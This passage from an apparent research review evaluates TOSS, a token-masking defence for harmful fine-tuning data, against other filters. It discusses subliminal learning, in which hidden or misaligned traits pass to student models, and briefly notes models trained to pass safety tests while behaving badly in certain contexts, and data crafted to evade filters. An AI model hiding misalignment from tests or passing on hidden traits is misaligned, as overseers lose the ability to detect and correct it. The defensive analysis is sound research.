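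A gentler fix is to add a small constant to both probabilities before taking the ratio. With a constant of 0.01, the rare token's score falls from 3.0 to 0.17, while the score for "lock" falls only from 2.30 to 1.95. Either fix could be tested on existing scores by counting the surnames and typing errors it removes from the mask.

### Risk carried over from earlier text

DataShield scores text by its hidden states, which depend on the current token and all the text before it. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the risk stays high after the word "bomb", so harmless words later in the answer also get high risk scores. They corrected this by replacing the risk q_t at each token with half its increase since the previous token, (q_t − q_{t−1})/2. This lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 14.1 to 9.4 percent on HarmBench and from 11.9 to 7.7 percent on HEx-PHI.

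These results do not carry over directly to TOSS, because a loss gap is already an increase. The scores of an answer's first t tokens add up to the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the answer so far:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}S_j=\ln\frac{P_h(y_1,\dots,y_t\mid x)}{P_u(y_1,\dots,y_t\mid x)}$$

This sum of token scores corresponds to DataShield's uncorrected risk, which can stay high after a harmful word. A single token's score is only the amount that token adds.

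Earlier text can distort a token's loss gap because both models predict each token from what came before. After the first step in instructions for a break-in, the safety-degraded model may predict "Next" while the utility model predicts a warning. The ordinary word "Next" would then score high. This score could be useful, since the word continues a harmful answer, but it could also use up part of the mask on text that teaches nothing dangerous.

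Subtracting the previous token's score, as DataShield does with its risk, would probably make the problem worse, because losses jump from one word to the next. In a mathematics solution where "42" scores −2.30 and the full stop after it scores 0, the subtraction would give the full stop +2.30 and make it look as risky as "lock". A better check would be to place the same neutral sentence after a harmful passage and after a harmless one, then compare the sentence's scores. This requires two forward passes for each version and no new training.

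### A fixed quota

Because TOSS always masks the same share of tokens, it can mask too much of a clean dataset and too little of a very harmful one.

The evidence that masking tokens in clean data hurts usefulness is weak. In the test without openly harmful answers, Li and colleagues masked a tenth of the tokens, and TOSS still had a win rate of 60.57 on SlimOrca. As they raised the discard ratio on the main mixture, usefulness rose and then fell. They think a small mask removes mostly uninformative tokens. TOSS did cause a different problem on harmless mathematics data, where it doubled false refusals.

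Too small a quota seems to cause more trouble. Li and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples, apparently keeping the discard ratio at 0.1. The first row is the main experiment, and all figures are win rates.

| Harmful examples | Anthropic test (safety) | HEx-PHI (safety) | SlimOrca (usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 88.82 | 87.54 | 68.37 |
| 30% | 76.54 | 69.71 | 65.79 |
| 50% | 81.15 | 69.35 | 65.67 |
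| 70% | 78.18 | 69.48 | 64.48 |

TOSS still beat SEAL on every test, but its HEx-PHI win rate dropped by almost 18 points between the first two rows and then stayed level. Each row's win rate is measured against a model trained on the same mixture without a mask. More harmful data should make that model easier to beat, so the lower win rates suggest that the TOSS models themselves were less safe. The quota is a plausible cause, since a mask that covers a tenth of the tokens can't cover most of the harmful text when half the examples are harmful. Training on the same mixtures with a larger discard ratio would test this.

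*GradShield* adjusts how much data it removes instead of using a fixed quota. It first fine-tunes on all the data and runs a safety test. If the model passes, it removes nothing. If the model fails, it checks whether two bell curves fit the distribution of scores much better than one. If they do, it treats the data in the higher-scoring curve as harmful and sets a threshold between the two. It then fine-tunes again, lowering the threshold if the model is still unsafe and raising it if the model has become less useful.

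One round of filtering was enough when 10 or 30 percent of the examples were harmful, leaving attack success rates of 1 and 2 percent respectively. At 50 percent harmful, the rate was 26 percent after one round and 1 percent after two. At 90 percent harmful, it was 95 percent after one round and 25 percent after two, so filtering can take several rounds even with an adaptive threshold.

TOSS could use the initial test without changing how it scores tokens, and a developer with harmless data would then not need to train the reference models. The threshold is harder to transfer. Whole examples may form a harmful group and a harmless group, but most tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words, so their scores may form one large group with a long tail. The procedure also depends entirely on the safety test. The researchers assume that the test measures safety correctly, and they exclude attacks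 that hide harmful behavior from it. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained would have passed many standard tests and still given misaligned answers in certain contexts.

### Tokens that depend on one another

TOSS scores each token without considering which other tokens the mask keeps. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, published in September 2026, gives an example of why a token's usefulness might depend on them. Suppose a prompt states that x = 3 and the answer contains the equations x² = 9 and 2y = 10. The fact in the prompt is useful if the model trains on the first equation, but not if it trains only on the second. A method that chooses the prompt text and the training tokens separately can keep the fact and drop the first equation, or keep the equation and drop the fact.

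The paper's method, BRIDGE, alternates between choosing prompt tokens and answer tokens. It removes the least useful prompt tokens, rescores the answer tokens using the remaining prompt, and repeats this four times. Wu, Chen and colleagues also derived an exact condition under which the repetition is unnecessary with their simplified scores. The original choice of tokens on one side, prompt or answer, remains best if the lowest-ranked token it keeps would still outrank the highest-ranked token it drops, whatever the method removes from the other side.

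With Llama-3.2-3B on the MATH problems, BRIDGE beat a version that scores everything once by 0.34 percentage points when both kept 90 percent of the prompt and answer tokens, by 0.92 points at 75 percent and by 1.66 at 50 percent. These are single runs, and BRIDGE's accuracy varied by about half a point between repeated runs elsewhere in the paper, so the smallest difference could easily be noise.

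TOSS usually masks 10 percent of the answer tokens and leaves the prompt alone, so this problem should affect it little. The experiments also measured mathematical accuracy, and safety could behave differently. They don't cover the dependence between tokens in the same answer, which matters most for TOSS. BRIDGE's formula changes an answer token's score when prompt tokens are removed, but not when other answer tokens are left out of the training loss.

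Masking "Sure" in a harmful answer may help little if the model still trains on the instructions that follow. A developer could test for this by starting the fine-tuned model's reply with a compliant phrase and checking whether it continues or still refuses.

### Harm without harmful-looking words

Some data can change a model's behavior in ways that have no visible connection to the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as owls, and had it write unrelated text, for instance by continuing lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the lists began to name the same animal as its favorite. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student of a cat-loving teacher answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Misaligned behavior can pass from teacher to student in the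 same way.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues summarize it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), if teacher and student start from the same base model, one small enough training step on any text the teacher generates moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favorite animal only paraphrased existing text. A preference for dolphins passed to the student about as strongly when the text contradicted it (18.1 percentage points) as when the text was unrelated (19.1 points).

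Later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different words, which is encouraging for token masking. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that a hidden preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to the student in seven of eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was within the noise.

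Finding divergence tokens also requires comparing models, as TOSS does, but at least one of the models must have the trait. Suppose an owl-loving teacher model gives the number 847 a probability of 0.03 and an ordinary model gives it 0.01. The loss gap between them is 1.10. There is no reason to expect that training a safety-degraded model on crime and violence would make 847 more likely. If both TOSS reference models also give it 0.01, its TOSS score is zero.

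General misalignment is a harder case. Training on harmful answers may change some of the same weights that make a teacher misaligned. If so, the teacher's number lists would score slightly above zero on average. But TOSS masks only tokens that stand out individually, so it would probably miss a small excess spread over thousands of numbers. The test most favorable to TOSS would have the safety-degraded model itself write the number lists, then check whether masking them with TOSS stops a student from becoming misaligned. If TOSS failed this test, it would be unlikely to catch a trait that its reference models lack.

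The way TOSS trains models may increase this risk, because Li and colleagues used LoRA throughout. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden traits often passed to the student with LoRA but usually did not when all the weights could change. Penalties that limit how far a model can change had a similar effect to LoRA. Defences such as PACT and STAR-DSS use penalties of this general kind, so they might also make transfer more likely, although Feng and colleagues did not test them. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer. In *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), the researchers altered the teacher's hidden states directly, and its bias passed to a student trained without LoRA.

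The danger also has limits. Most evidence comes from teachers and students with the same base model, and results across different models are mixed. Even similar traits transfer unevenly. When Egan and colleagues used news summaries as training data, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. A trait can also disappear when the system prompt changes between training and testing.

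Egan and colleagues point out that the earlier defences, including masking divergence tokens, require knowing which trait to look for, whereas their method, STIFLE, does not. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and identifies the change in the weights that is most consistent across them, because the hidden trait should appear each time while the skills needed vary by task. Removing this change from a model trained on another of the teacher's datasets suppressed the hidden animal preference and left task performance almost intact. The experiments covered only animal preferences in one Qwen model, and a customer with a single dataset could not use the method. Such a customer would do better to find out which model wrote the data and test that model directly. People can also write data to get past a known filter, so a low score alone is never a good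 reason to trust data from an unknown source.
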